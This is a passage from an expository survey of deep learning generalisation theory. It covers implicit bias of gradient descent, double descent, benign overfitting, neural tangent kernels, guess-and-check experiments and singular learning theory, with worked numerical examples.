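Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that when a hypothesis class is too rich for the amount of data, no measure can accurately estimate the true error in every case using only the class, the training set and the learned hypothesis.

Suppose all mail consists of 20,000 equally likely messages, the class contains every way of labelling them, and a filter fits its 10,000 training messages perfectly. The filter may be right about every message and come from a procedure that always returns this filter when it fits, in which case its true error is zero. Or the procedure may have picked it arbitrarily from all the filters that fit. Its true error is then typically about 25% or more, by the averaging behind the no-free-lunch theorem. The filter and the training set are the same in both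 cases, so any estimate based only on them must be wrong by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one case.

Gastpar and colleagues show that such cases are common. Every estimator is off by at least about this much in roughly half the cases of at least one of the two kinds. As in the no-free-lunch theorem, they make no assumptions about how labels relate to inputs.

Knowing the training procedure helps, but it isn't always enough to estimate a model's error accurately. Gastpar and colleagues give an example in which each input is a list of d numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is the remainder when a weighted sum of those numbers is divided by 11. The weights are unknown. The learner sees fewer than d examples and favours some of the possible rules. Its error is zero if it returns the right rule and 10/11 otherwise. They prove that, averaged over the possible rules, no estimator comes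 within 45 percentage points of the true error more than 60% of the time, even with a complete description of the learner, while choosing between the two values by coin toss would be right half the time.

The learner does well when the true rule is among those it favours, but the data are too few to show whether it is. To give a tight bound, a theorist must therefore assume something about the task, or assume that the learner lacks this kind of preference. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions explicitly. They also acknowledge that others may read their results differently, for example by arguing that a bound can be useful without being tight in every case.

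### How much the results refute

These experiments refute the explanation that networks predict well because training confines them to a class of functions too small to fit random labels. They do not contradict any theorem of statistical learning theory. Zhang and colleagues' networks had far too few training examples for the VC bounds to be informative.

Nagarajan and Kolter's result shows a limit of uniform convergence as a method of proof, since a direct calculation does guarantee a low true error in their linear example. Their argument applies to bounds that limit the difference between sample error and true error in both directions. The mirrored set violates such a bound in the harmless direction, where a filter looks worse on the sample than it really is, so a bound that limited only the harmful direction could in principle still work. However, they show that PAC-Bayes bounds, which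 cover networks with randomly varied weights and are usually one-sided in this way, run into the same problem in their example. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay or other regularisation.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) found no satisfactory explanation in the work that followed the 2016 experiments. LawrenceC writes that those experiments "arguably killed" classical deep learning theory, but admits that this is an exaggeration and that the field was not especially healthy before. LawrenceC wants more theoretical research but does not expect the classical approach to succeed. A commenter on the essay objects that the failure of one idea, such as the VC dimension, matters little if newer theories use other notions of generalisation. The computer scientist Andrew Gordon Wilson goes further and argues that no rethinking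 was needed. The section on error bounds for large networks examines his view.

The simplest guarantee in the theory still works for these networks. A trained network is a single fixed hypothesis, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its error on examples kept out of training. The unregularised Inception network got 14.25% of 10,000 test photographs wrong. If nobody used those photographs to choose the network, its true error is between about 12.9% and 15.6% with 95% confidence, however many weights it has. Gastpar and colleagues point out that such a measurement does little to explain why a network predicts well. The interval also applies only to photographs from the same source as the test set.

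## How the training procedure selects among models that fit

If many weight settings fit the training data exactly and training still finds one that predicts well, there must be an *inductive bias*, meaning whatever makes a learner choose one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. Gradient descent itself may be the source of this bias. In *Deep learning: a statistical viewpoint* (2021), Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin conjecture that surplus weights let gradient descent find exact fits, that it favours simple ones among them, and that the noise these fits absorb does little harm to their predictions. The best-established results are for linear models, and researchers still dispute how far they apply to real networks.

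### The shortest exact fit

Suppose the model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ again has a single training example with inputs 1 and 2, but the correct output is now 5. The weights (1, 2) and (5, 0) both fit it exactly. On the new input (0, 1), the weights (1, 2) predict 2 and the weights (5, 0) predict 0. The training data give no reason to trust either prediction more.

Gradient descent on half the squared error adds step size × error × inputs to the weights, so every step moves them in the direction (1, 2). With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weights from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1) and cuts the error from 5 to 2.5. The second moves them to (0.75, 1.5) and cuts the error to 1.25. The error keeps halving and the weights approach (1, 2). They cannot approach (5, 0), because every step moves the second weight twice as far as the first.

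The point (1, 2) is also the exact fit with the smallest *norm*, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Its norm is about 2.24, and that of (5, 0) is 5. For any linear model with more weights than examples, gradient descent on the squared error converges to the least-norm exact fit when it starts at zero. Each step adds only multiples of the training inputs to the weights. Any other exact fit has an extra component that doesn't affect the predictions on the training examples but increases the norm.

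This bias comes from the procedure and its starting point. If training starts at (5, 0), the error is already zero and the weights stay there. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. In this example it moves both weights by nearly the same amount, so training from zero ends near (1.67, 1.67), and the model predicts 1.67 for the new input.

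### The widest margin

Classifiers usually train on a different loss, log(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score for the right answer, positive when the classifier is correct. This loss has no minimum. If a linear rule is right on every example, doubling its weights doubles every score and lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training. The predicted labels, however, depend only on the direction of the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction the weights converge to.

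Their theorem covers linear rules without a constant term, on training data that some such rule classifies perfectly. For any starting point and any small enough step size, after t steps

weights = ŵ · log t + a remainder that grows at most like log log t.

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1. It defines the *maximum-margin* separator, the boundary whose distance from the nearest training example is as large as possible. (In the error bounds of the previous section, the margin was a difference between scores instead of a distance.)

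Soudry and colleagues illustrate this with the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in one class and the same points with both signs reversed in the other. The sign of the first number separates the classes, but two of the points lie only 0.5 from that boundary. The sign of the sum of the two numbers also separates them, and all four points are then about 1.41 from the boundary. Gradient descent converges to the second rule. The two rules classify some new points differently, such as (1, −2).

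The reason is that each example affects the weights in proportion to roughly e^(−s), where s is its score. An example with a score of 10 has about 22,000 times the effect of one with a score of 20. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary still matter, and training moves the boundary away from them. Zhao compares the role of maximum margin in classification to that of least norm in regression. In *Discussion on generalization and margins* (2020), Hsu describes a simple model in which the two coincide because, with far more inputs than examples, every training example lies exactly on the margin.

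Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The training loss falls like 1/t, but the distance from that direction falls only like 1/log t, so halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. Soudry and colleagues also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes through the data and tested it on held-out images.

| Passes | Training error | Held-out loss | Held-out error |
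|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The held-out loss more than doubled while the held-out error fell. The theorem accounts for this, because growing weights increase the model's confidence in its remaining mistakes without increasing their number. An engineer who stopped training when the loss began to rise would have kept a worse classifier. However, the table is weak evidence that a widening margin improves predictions, because nearly all the improvement came before the training error reached zero, and the last 2,000 passes reduced the held-out error by just 0.02 percentage points.

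For networks with several layers, Soudry and colleagues proved the result only when training adjusts a single layer and the hidden units eventually stop switching on and off. According to *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026), Lyu and Li extended it in 2020 to *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. They also measured growing margins on handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs. But there is no generally known correspondence between a short weight vector in a deep network and a simple function. The result also depends on the loss and the optimiser. Soudry and colleagues report that losses with a heavier tail do not lead to the maximum margin, and that Adam reached a different separator in their test.

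### Why test error can fall twice

In textbooks, the trade-off between approximation error and estimation error gives a U-shaped curve, with the lowest test error at a medium-sized model. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended the curve past the size at which the model can fit every training example. Test error peaked around that size and then fell again, which they called *double descent*. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that Belkin and colleagues found it in random forests as well as neural networks. A random forest averages many decision trees and does not use gradient descent, so double descent is not unique to models trained by gradient descent.

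Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are n training examples and p inputs, each an independent draw from a bell curve with variance 1. The outcomes contain noise with variance σ². If the model includes all the inputs that matter, fitting the noise adds an average squared error of

σ² · p / (n − p − 1) for p below n − 1, and

σ² · n / (p − n − 1) for p above n + 1, if the learner picks the least-norm fit.

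Both expressions grow without bound as p approaches n. With exactly as many weights as examples, there is generally only one exact fit, and it must reproduce all the noise, even if this takes enormous weights. With more weights there are many exact fits, and the shortest has much smaller weights.

The table uses 100 examples and σ² = 1. Twenty inputs matter equally and together contribute a variance of 1 to the outcome. Any further inputs are irrelevant. The errors shown exclude the unavoidable noise.

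| Inputs used | Average excess error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 100 | no finite average |
| 110 | 11.2 |
| 200 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 |

The error follows a U-shape from 10 to 90 inputs, peaks at 100, and then falls again. Near the peak, more data can also increase the error. With 110 inputs, the excess error is about 1.4 for 50 examples and 11.2 for 100, because the additional examples bring the model closer to the threshold. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran et al., 2020) reported that larger models and more data can each make deep networks perform worse too.

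In this example, the second descent does not produce a useful model, because an excess error of 1.0 is what a model would get by ignoring all the inputs and always predicting the average. Fitting the noise does almost no harm to the predictions of the least-norm model with 1,000 inputs, but that model spreads the real pattern over all 1,000 weights and loses 90% of it. A large model can beat the best small one only if the data have a more favourable structure.

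### When fitting noise does little harm

*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2020), by Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler, describes that structure in terms of the data's *spectrum*, the list of variances along perpendicular directions in the input space. In the favourable case, a few directions have large variance and carry the real pattern, while a great many others have small variances of similar size.

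Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 100 strong directions with variance 1, and a million weak directions with variance 0.0001. The least-norm fit can correct for the noise in each example by using that example's weak part. The weak parts of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so a correction for one hardly changes the prediction for another, or for a new input. With k strong and M weak directions, the added error is about

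σ² · (k/n + n/M) = σ² · (0.01 + 0.01),

or 2% of the noise variance, even though the model reproduces all the noise in its training data. If the weak variances λ are unequal, the theorem replaces M by (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²) and holds up to constant factors. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin describe such a fit as a simple component that is useful for prediction plus a "spiky" one that absorbs the noise. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear filter has the same structure, with its random inputs as the weak directions.

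The condition can fail in several ways:

- With only 20,000 weak directions, there is too little room for the corrections, and they add about as much error as the noise itself.
- If the variances fall off quickly, for example like 1/i² for the i-th direction, the added error stays at a fixed share of the noise however many examples there are.
- If the million weak directions each have variance 0.1, they absorb much of the real pattern as well as the noise, and the fit keeps only about 9% of it. The table's last row is a case of this kind.

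### The neural tangent kernel

In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler connected these linear results to neural networks. Take two inputs, x and x′. For each weight, multiply the slope of the output at x by the slope of the output at x′, and add up the products over all weights. The total, K(x, x′), is the *neural tangent kernel*. After one small gradient step on the example x′,

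change in the prediction at x = step size × error at x′ × K(x, x′).

The kernel therefore measures how much learning about one input affects the prediction for another. It normally changes as the weights change, but Jacot and colleagues showed that, with a suitable scaling, it keeps its starting value throughout training in the limit of infinite width. The network then trains like a linear model with one feature per weight, and on squared error it converges to the exact fit whose weights are closest to the starting weights.

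The table of numbers in Du and colleagues' convergence theorem is this kernel for a network with one hidden layer. The kernel is about 0.167 for two inputs of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees, and 0.5 for either input paired with itself. If such a network starts with an output of zero and is trained to output 1 for one of these inputs, it will predict 0.167/0.5, or about 0.33, for the other.

A fixed kernel also determines the order of learning. Training fits a pattern across the examples at a rate proportional to the kernel's matching eigenvalue. If the rates for two patterns are 1 and 0.01, after 5 units of time the network has fitted 99% of the first and 5% of the second. Stopping early leaves the slow patterns mostly unfitted, which helps if they are mainly noise but otherwise hurts.

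The fixed kernel comes from the network's design and random starting weights, so it is the same whatever the labels are. Two networks, one learning to tell cats from dogs and the other indoor scenes from outdoor ones, would treat the same photographs as similar. The hidden features also barely change during training, as in Du and colleagues' proof. The essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* points out that small networks have outperformed their own tangent kernels, so the theory leaves out something that helps them. Under a different scaling, the *mean-field* limit, the distance the weights move does not shrink as the network gets wider, and the features do change. For several years, mean-field theory covered only two-layer networks.

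### A kernel that changes during training

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) allows the kernel to change. It treats the network's outputs on all the training examples as a single vector. A direction in the space of these vectors is a pattern of changes to the outputs, such as raising the output for one example and lowering it for another. The *signal channel* consists of the directions along which training reduced the loss at some point in the run. The *reservoir* consists of the directions along which training never reduced the loss.

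Suppose two training examples have identical inputs but the labels 4 and 6. The network must give both the same output, so training can move that output towards 5 but cannot fit both labels. The disagreement between the labels lies in the reservoir. It remains as training error, but it never affects a prediction because its two contributions to the gradient cancel. Litman and Guo prove that, in general, error in the reservoir has no influence on the prediction for any test input.

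This protects only against noise that the network has not fitted. A network with zero training error has no error left in the reservoir, so all the noise in its labels has gone through the signal channel. Litman and Guo also argue that the network absorbs this noise more slowly than real patterns. Real patterns pull the weights the same way in batch after batch, so their effect grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows like the square root. After 10,000 steps the ratio is 10,000 to 100. Noise also leaves a small steady pull, which shrinks as the training set grows, provided that replacing two examples hardly changes the gradient. But a network can still absorb noise slowly, and Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted even random labels.

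Litman and Guo's main theorem concerns the real patterns. For squared loss and infinitely small training steps,

change in test predictions = A · change in training predictions,

where A is a matrix calculated from the kernels along the path that training took. The relation is exact however much the kernel changes. In their experiment, the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the true ones and a relative error of 16.5%. The change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's initial size and settled at 2.4 times, so this network was far from the fixed-kernel limit. The match is close, though not exact as in the theorem.

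The theorem can't be used to forecast how a network will do, because calculating A requires the test inputs and a record of the whole training run. Anyone who has both can run the trained network on those inputs. Litman and Guo also prove that the training record alone is not enough to predict a network's output on a new input. Their proof adds a term to the output of any network that is zero on the training inputs whatever the weights are, but varies with the weights on one new input. The original and modified networks have the same outputs, gradients and losses at every step of training, but give different outputs on the new input.

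To rule this out, they assume that the network's output varies smoothly with its input and that the training examples leave no large gaps. Halving the gaps in d dimensions takes about 2^d times as many examples, or about a million times as many for d = 20. They acknowledge that the bound is most informative for data with few dimensions.

The theory has been more useful for improving training. Litman and Guo derived a rule that holds back the update to a weight when the examples in a batch push it in directions that conflict too much. On a modular arithmetic task, a network trained with the rule reached 95% held-out accuracy after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard version of Adam. They also fine-tuned a small language model on human preferences after reversing the preference in 30% of the training pairs, and the rule raised its accuracy on clean pairs from 56.6% to 64.1%. These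 gains suggest the theory correctly identifies one way noise gets into a network. The rule's guarantee covers the expected effect of a single small step on fresh data.

### From an explanation to a promise

Some of this work yields guarantees before training. Hsu describes Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky's theorem on classification with wide ReLU networks. If the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide network can separate the classes with a margin, gradient descent reaches an error of ε with a width that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). For the spam filter, the company would have to know that this margin exists for all the mail it will ever receive, which 10,000 messages cannot establish. Benign overfitting has a similar requirement. A sample can be used to estimate the larger variances, but the theorem also requires the real pattern to lie mostly along the directions with those variances, and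 the weak directions to be numerous enough.

The alternative is to measure a quantity after training, such as the margin the network achieved. The maximum-margin theorem cannot replace that measurement, because it applies equally to random labels if the model has enough input variables to fit them. Hsu objects that calculating a bound from the trained model is not an analysis of the bias that produced the model, and recommends studying that bias directly.

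In the earlier example where all the spam came from unknown senders, the rule that gradient descent selects can depend on how an engineer codes the inputs. Suppose the filter has two inputs, one for an unknown sender and one for a fraudulent offer. All the spam in the training data has both features and all the wanted mail has neither. The filter should output 1 for spam and 0 for wanted mail, and it blocks a message if the output is above 0.5. If an engineer codes an unknown sender as 2 and a fraudulent offer as 1, the least-norm fit has weights of 0.4 and 0.2 and makes no training errors. A harmless message from a stranger scores 0.8, and the filter blocks it. A fraudulent offer from a hacked account in the address book scores 0.2 and goes through. If the engineer had swapped the two codes, the filter would have handled both messages correctly.

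## How the architecture favours simple functions

According to the *volume hypothesis*, trained networks predict well because most of the weight settings that fit the training data also give good predictions on new data, so even a random choice among them would usually work. On this view, most of the inductive bias comes from the network's architecture (its arrangement of units and connections) rather than from gradient descent.

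### Many settings for the same function

A very small network shows how an architecture can favour some functions. It has one input x and two hidden ReLU units, and its output is a₁·ReLU(b₁x) + a₂·ReLU(b₂x). If each of the four weights is −1, 0 or 1, there are 81 settings. Some functions come from many more of these settings than others:

| Function | Settings that compute it |
|---|---|
| Zero for every input | 29 |
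| ReLU(x) | 10 |
| x | 2 |
| The absolute value of x | 2 |
| 2·ReLU(x) | 1 |

A unit contributes nothing if either of its weights is zero, which is true of five of its nine settings. For the network to compute ReLU(x), one unit computes the function and the other can have any of those five settings. Either unit can take either role, so ten settings of the network compute ReLU(x). The absolute value needs both units, so neither can have any of those five settings.

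Suppose the only training example has input 1 and output 1. Fourteen settings fit it, of which ten compute ReLU(x), two compute x and two compute the absolute value. A random choice among them gives ReLU(x) 71% of the time. This works well if ReLU(x) is the true function, but if the true function is the absolute value, a random choice gives wrong predictions for negative inputs 86% of the time.

### Random networks and Boolean functions

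In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) measured this preference in a larger network, with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and a yes-or-no output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

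Researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would appear twice. Instead, the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7 · r), which is 1.1% for the most common and 0.11% for the tenth. If this pattern continues through all the functions, their probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, though the rarest functions are too rare for anyone to check.

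The common functions were all simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity by writing each function's 128 answers as a string of bits and estimating how far the string could be compressed. They relied on an earlier theoretical argument that a function's probability is at most 2^(−aK + b), where K is its approximate complexity and a and b are constants for the network. This resembles Solomonoff's weighting of programs by their length. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so although complex functions must be rare, some simple functions can be rare too.

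The trained network's predictions got worse as the target function became more complex, and were poor for random targets. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that a network biased towards some functions must do worse on others. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that real tasks mostly have structure and therefore suit a network biased towards simple functions.

Random networks matter for this argument only if training selects functions in a similar way. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained networks between 10,000 and a million times on the same data from different random starts. They counted two trained networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of test examples. They compared how often training found each function with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the data would compute it.

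The two frequencies agreed closely for several architectures, both on images of digits and clothing and on film reviews. The estimated probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and gradient descent mostly found the functions with the highest probability, which also had low test error. Smaller differences depended on details such as the batch size and the version of gradient descent. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues reported that the preference for simple Boolean functions is just strong enough to offset the much greater number of complex ones.

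The estimate for random weights is the weak point of the comparison. Mingard and colleagues could not sample enough networks that fit the data, so they used an approximation that is exact only at infinite width. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) object that the approximation therefore does not apply to practical networks.

### Guessing weights until they fit

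A more direct test is *guess-and-check*, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network fits every training example. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) reported that networks found this way predict about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. The experiments used LeNet, a small image network, with more than 10,000 weights and only 2 to 32 training images from two categories. Larger training sets are impractical because, even with 32 images, coin tosses would match all the labels only once in about 4.3 billion tries.

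Chiang and colleagues also showed that the same network could fit every training image and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Weights that fit the training data but generalise badly therefore exist, but guessing weights at random rarely finds them.

Chiang and colleagues compared networks with a similar training loss. They acknowledge that gradient descent would do much better without this restriction, because most guessed networks have a higher loss. Peleg and Hein found a further problem with the starting weights for gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues drew each one between −1 and 1, which is large for this network. Large weights produce large scores, so the loss is already tiny once every training image is on the right side of the boundary. The gradient then nearly vanishes, and training stops with a narrow margin.

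Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, collecting 2,000 networks for each method:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, large starting weights | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

The size of the weights makes no difference to guess-and-check, because multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant leaves the labels unchanged.

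They then varied the size of the network. Making it wider improved the networks trained by gradient descent but hardly affected the guessed ones, so the benefit of width came from the training procedure. Making it deeper harmed both similarly, so the harm came from the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Yotam Alexander and colleagues, 2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a product of matrices stands in for a network. It proves that guess-and-check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than chance, while gradient descent still predicts well. It also proves that guess-and-check improves with depth, meaning more matrices in the product. In Peleg and Hein's setting, by contrast, depth hurt guess-and-check. Width did not help it in either setting.

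The preference for simple functions also depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues replaced the usual network with one designed not to have this preference, and guess-and-check no longer produced networks that generalised. Replacing the loss function did not have this effect.

### Why a small explanation is enough

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that guess-and-check generalises if a sufficiently small network, the *teacher*, could have produced the labels. The learner guesses all the weights of a larger network, the *student*, uniformly at random. Each weight takes one of Q values, including zero.

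The first step of the proof limits the number of guesses. Let p be the probability that a random student computes exactly the same function as the teacher. Such a student fits any training set that the teacher has labelled, so the learner needs at most 1/p guesses on average. The learner could have written down all its guesses before seeing the data. They therefore act like a finite hypothesis class with about 1/p members, and a version of the finite-class formula applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the student has a true error below ε if the number of examples n is more than

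(ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

The second step shows that p is not too small. Suppose a spam filter has 100 inputs, the student has one hidden layer of 1,000 units, and the teacher has only 5 units. The student computes the teacher's function if 5 of its units have the same weights as the teacher's units and the other 995 have an outgoing weight of zero, whatever their incoming weights. This fixes 500 incoming and 1,000 outgoing weights, or 1,500 of the student's 101,000 weights. If Q = 16, p is at least 16^(−1,500), so ln(1/p) is at most 4,159.

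With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 417,000 examples are then enough. The ordinary finite-class formula, applied to every setting of the student's weights, gives about 28 million. Each extra hidden unit adds 101 weights to the student, but only the outgoing weight has to be zero to switch the unit off. In deeper networks, a surplus unit has many outgoing weights, so it is less likely to be switched off by chance. Buzaglo and colleagues show that this problem largely disappears if each unit also has a single multiplier, as in many practical networks, because setting the multiplier to zero switches the unit off.

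Nobody could run this procedure on the example, because 16^1,500 has 1,807 digits. The theorem is about proportions. Good and bad fits are both extremely rare among all weight settings, but with enough data, only a tiny share of the fits are bad.

The proof requires that a small teacher exists. Random labels generally have no small teacher, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them, and it avoids the problem with bounds that give the same value for true and random labels. For real data, nobody knows how small a teacher can be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated that their bound would match the roughly 30% error of ResNet18, a standard image network, on ImageNet if there were a teacher with an eighth of ResNet18's width and about 241,000 weights. They could not check whether one exists, because training such a small network might fail even if good weights for it exist.

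If RSA is secure, the theorem also implies that gradient descent cannot behave like guess-and-check on every task. Given unlimited time, guess-and-check would learn Alice's decoding rule from a moderate number of examples, but gradient descent cannot do so in any feasible number of steps. The close agreement that Mingard and colleagues found must therefore depend on the kind of task.

### Real-valued weights and wrong labels

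The probability of guessing a weight exactly is 1/Q in this argument, but zero if the weight can be any real number. Buzaglo and colleagues extended their result to such weights only for two-layer networks. Madhow and Wang (2026) extended it to ReLU networks of any depth in *Deep lifts*. Their learner picks uniformly at random from all settings of the weights between −M and M that bring each output within a small tolerance τ of its training label.

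They assume that a small network, called a *witness*, matches the true function to within τ/2 on every possible input. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the large network is wrong by more than τ is then at most of the order of

w · d · W · D / n.

Here w is the width of the witness (the number of units in each layer) and d its depth (the number of layers). W and D are the width and depth of the large network, and n is the number of examples. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and the numbers of inputs and outputs.

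For a witness of width 10 and depth 3 inside a network of width 1,000 and depth 10, the product is 300,000, so the bound is informative only when n is well above that. The VC dimension of the large network is on the order of W²D², or 100 million, so the witness reduces the required n by a factor of more than 300. The bound holds for the smallest witness that exists, so nobody has to find it or know its size.

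The proof compares two volumes in the space of weights. To show that many good fits exist, Madhow and Wang place a copy of the witness inside the large network and let each copied weight vary within a narrow range. They give the surplus units strongly negative constant terms, so that their ReLUs output zero and the weights leading out of them can take any value. The factor d appears because small changes to the copied weights can grow from layer to layer, so the weights of a deeper witness generally have to stay within a narrower range.

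Bad fits are networks that fit n random examples but are wrong on more than a fraction t of inputs. By the same reasoning as in the finite-class formula, they take up, on average, at most e^(−tn) of the volume of all weight settings. With enough examples, this is negligible compared with the volume around the witness.

Madhow and Wang also allow an adversary to change m of the n labels by a limited amount. The learner still has to fit all the labels, including the wrong ones, and the rate becomes

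W · (w · D + m) · d / n.

The proof adds extra units to the witness network to produce a narrow spike at each example with a changed label. The combined network fits the wrong labels but remains correct almost everywhere else, much as in benign overfitting. The large network must be wide enough to contain these extra units.

This guarantee covers only very clean data. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and the network has a width of 1,000, the bound is above 100%. Madhow and Wang say the main limitation of their work is the unrealistic learning rule. The rule lets them isolate the effect of the architecture, but no one trains networks with it.

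### Singular learning theory

*Singular learning theory*, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators, also relates learning to the volume of good weight settings. It concerns Bayesian learners, which start with a probability for every weight setting, update these probabilities as data arrive, and average the predictions of all the settings, weighted by probability. Standard theorems about this process assume that changing the weights always changes the function. Models that violate this assumption, including neural networks, are called *singular*.

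The model y = a·b·x is a simple example. Suppose the true slope is zero, the outcomes contain noise with variance 1, and x has an average square of 1. The excess log loss is then (ab)²/2. It is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the best settings of a and b form a cross. In the ordinary model y = a·x₁ + b·x₂, with two unrelated inputs and true weights of zero, only the point (0, 0) is best.

If both weights range from −1 to 1, the share of settings with a low excess loss is:

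| Excess loss at most | y = a·b·x | y = a·x₁ + b·x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 33% | 0.79% |
| 0.00005 | 5.6% | 0.0079% |

The *learning coefficient* λ describes how quickly this share shrinks as the limit t on the excess loss is reduced. For small t, the share is proportional to t^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. In the ordinary model, reducing t by a factor of 100 reduces the share by the same factor, so λ is 1, half the number of weights. For y = a·b·x, the product ab must lie within s = √(2t) of zero. The share of settings for which it does is s · (1 + ln(1/s)), so λ is 1/2. This model has two weights, but its learning coefficient is the same as that of the one-weight model y = c·x.

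Watanabe proved that, as the number of examples n grows, a Bayesian learner's expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by about

λ / n.

After 1,000 examples, the excess is about 0.0005 for y = a·b·x and 0.001 for the ordinary model. The mathematician Daniel Murfet gives a rule for finding λ in his interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. Under this rule, λ is 4 if the loss near its minimum behaves like a sum of eight squares, even if the model has ten weights.

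The coefficient λ also affects which solution the learner gives the most probability at a given sample size n. Apart from smaller terms, the logarithm of a region's total probability is −n · L − λ · ln n, where L is the lowest expected loss in the region. Suppose one solution has λ = 4 and another has λ = 10 but a loss 0.01 lower. The learner gives more probability to the first until it has about 5,100 examples, then to the second.

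Murfet told Filan that experiments with small models confirm such switches. He and his colleagues also found distinct stages in the training of a language model with three million weights. But the theory describes how a Bayesian learner changes with more data, and no theorem connects this to the course of gradient descent.

### Whether a result for endless data explains generalisation

In 2023 Joar Skalse, one of Mingard's co-authors, argued that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks predict well. He pointed out that VC theory already explains good predictions from unlimited data, so the puzzle is why networks do well with limited data. He had no strong objection to treating gradient descent as Bayesian learning, because he considered them similar in practice.

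He also argued that a low λ need not mean a simple function, and gave a polynomial model with 15 weights as an example. The same is true of a model with two weights, y = a·x⁴ + b³. If the only training example is x = 1, y = 1, both the constant function y = 1 (a = 0, b = 1) and y = x⁴ (a = 1, b = 0) fit it. To keep the constant term within 0.001 of its target, b must be within about 0.0003 of 1 for the constant function, but can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1 for x⁴. The settings near x⁴ take up about 300 times as much area, and λ is 2/3 there, compared with 1 near the constant function, so this model favours the more complicated function.

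Murfet replied that the puzzle consists of two questions. He thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with surplus weights can predict well at all. He agreed with Skalse that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, but he thinks it narrows this second question to why networks have a low λ on such data. He also holds that only experiments can show whether a formula for infinite data is accurate at realistic sample sizes. The formula had worked surprisingly well in small models.

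Skalse's criticism holds for which function a network learns from limited data. λ depends on how the weights produce the function, which the general theory doesn't specify. Buzaglo and colleagues' count supplies this for the case where a small network generated the data. A larger network then has surplus units whose weights can vary freely, which tends to lower λ. A commenter on Skalse's essay made a similar argument, and Skalse asked whether it simply assumes that the network's inductive bias matches the world. The argument does assume that small networks describe the world well, as do the theorems about random guessing.

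### Architecture or optimiser

Peleg and Hein's figures can be used to roughly separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training procedure. On their task, chance accuracy is 50%, guess-and-check reached 82.8%, and gradient descent with proper initialization reached 96.3%. The architecture alone therefore accounts for about 70% of the improvement over chance. But the guessed networks made more than four times as many errors, so the training procedure matters a great deal when a low error rate is needed. These figures come from 16 images of two digits, and the experiment cannot be repeated with a training set of ordinary size.

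Neither source of bias ensures that the simplest fit is the behaviour the makers wanted. Suppose again that all the spam in the training data came from unknown senders. In the student with 1,000 hidden units, a rule that blocks every unknown sender might need one unit, and a rule that recognises fraudulent offers five. The first rule fixes 1,100 weights and the second 1,500, so by this count random guessing is 16^400 times as likely to find the first. Buzaglo and colleagues' guarantee would still hold, because the two rules agree on all mail from the same source as the training data.

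## Error bounds for large trained networks, from 2017

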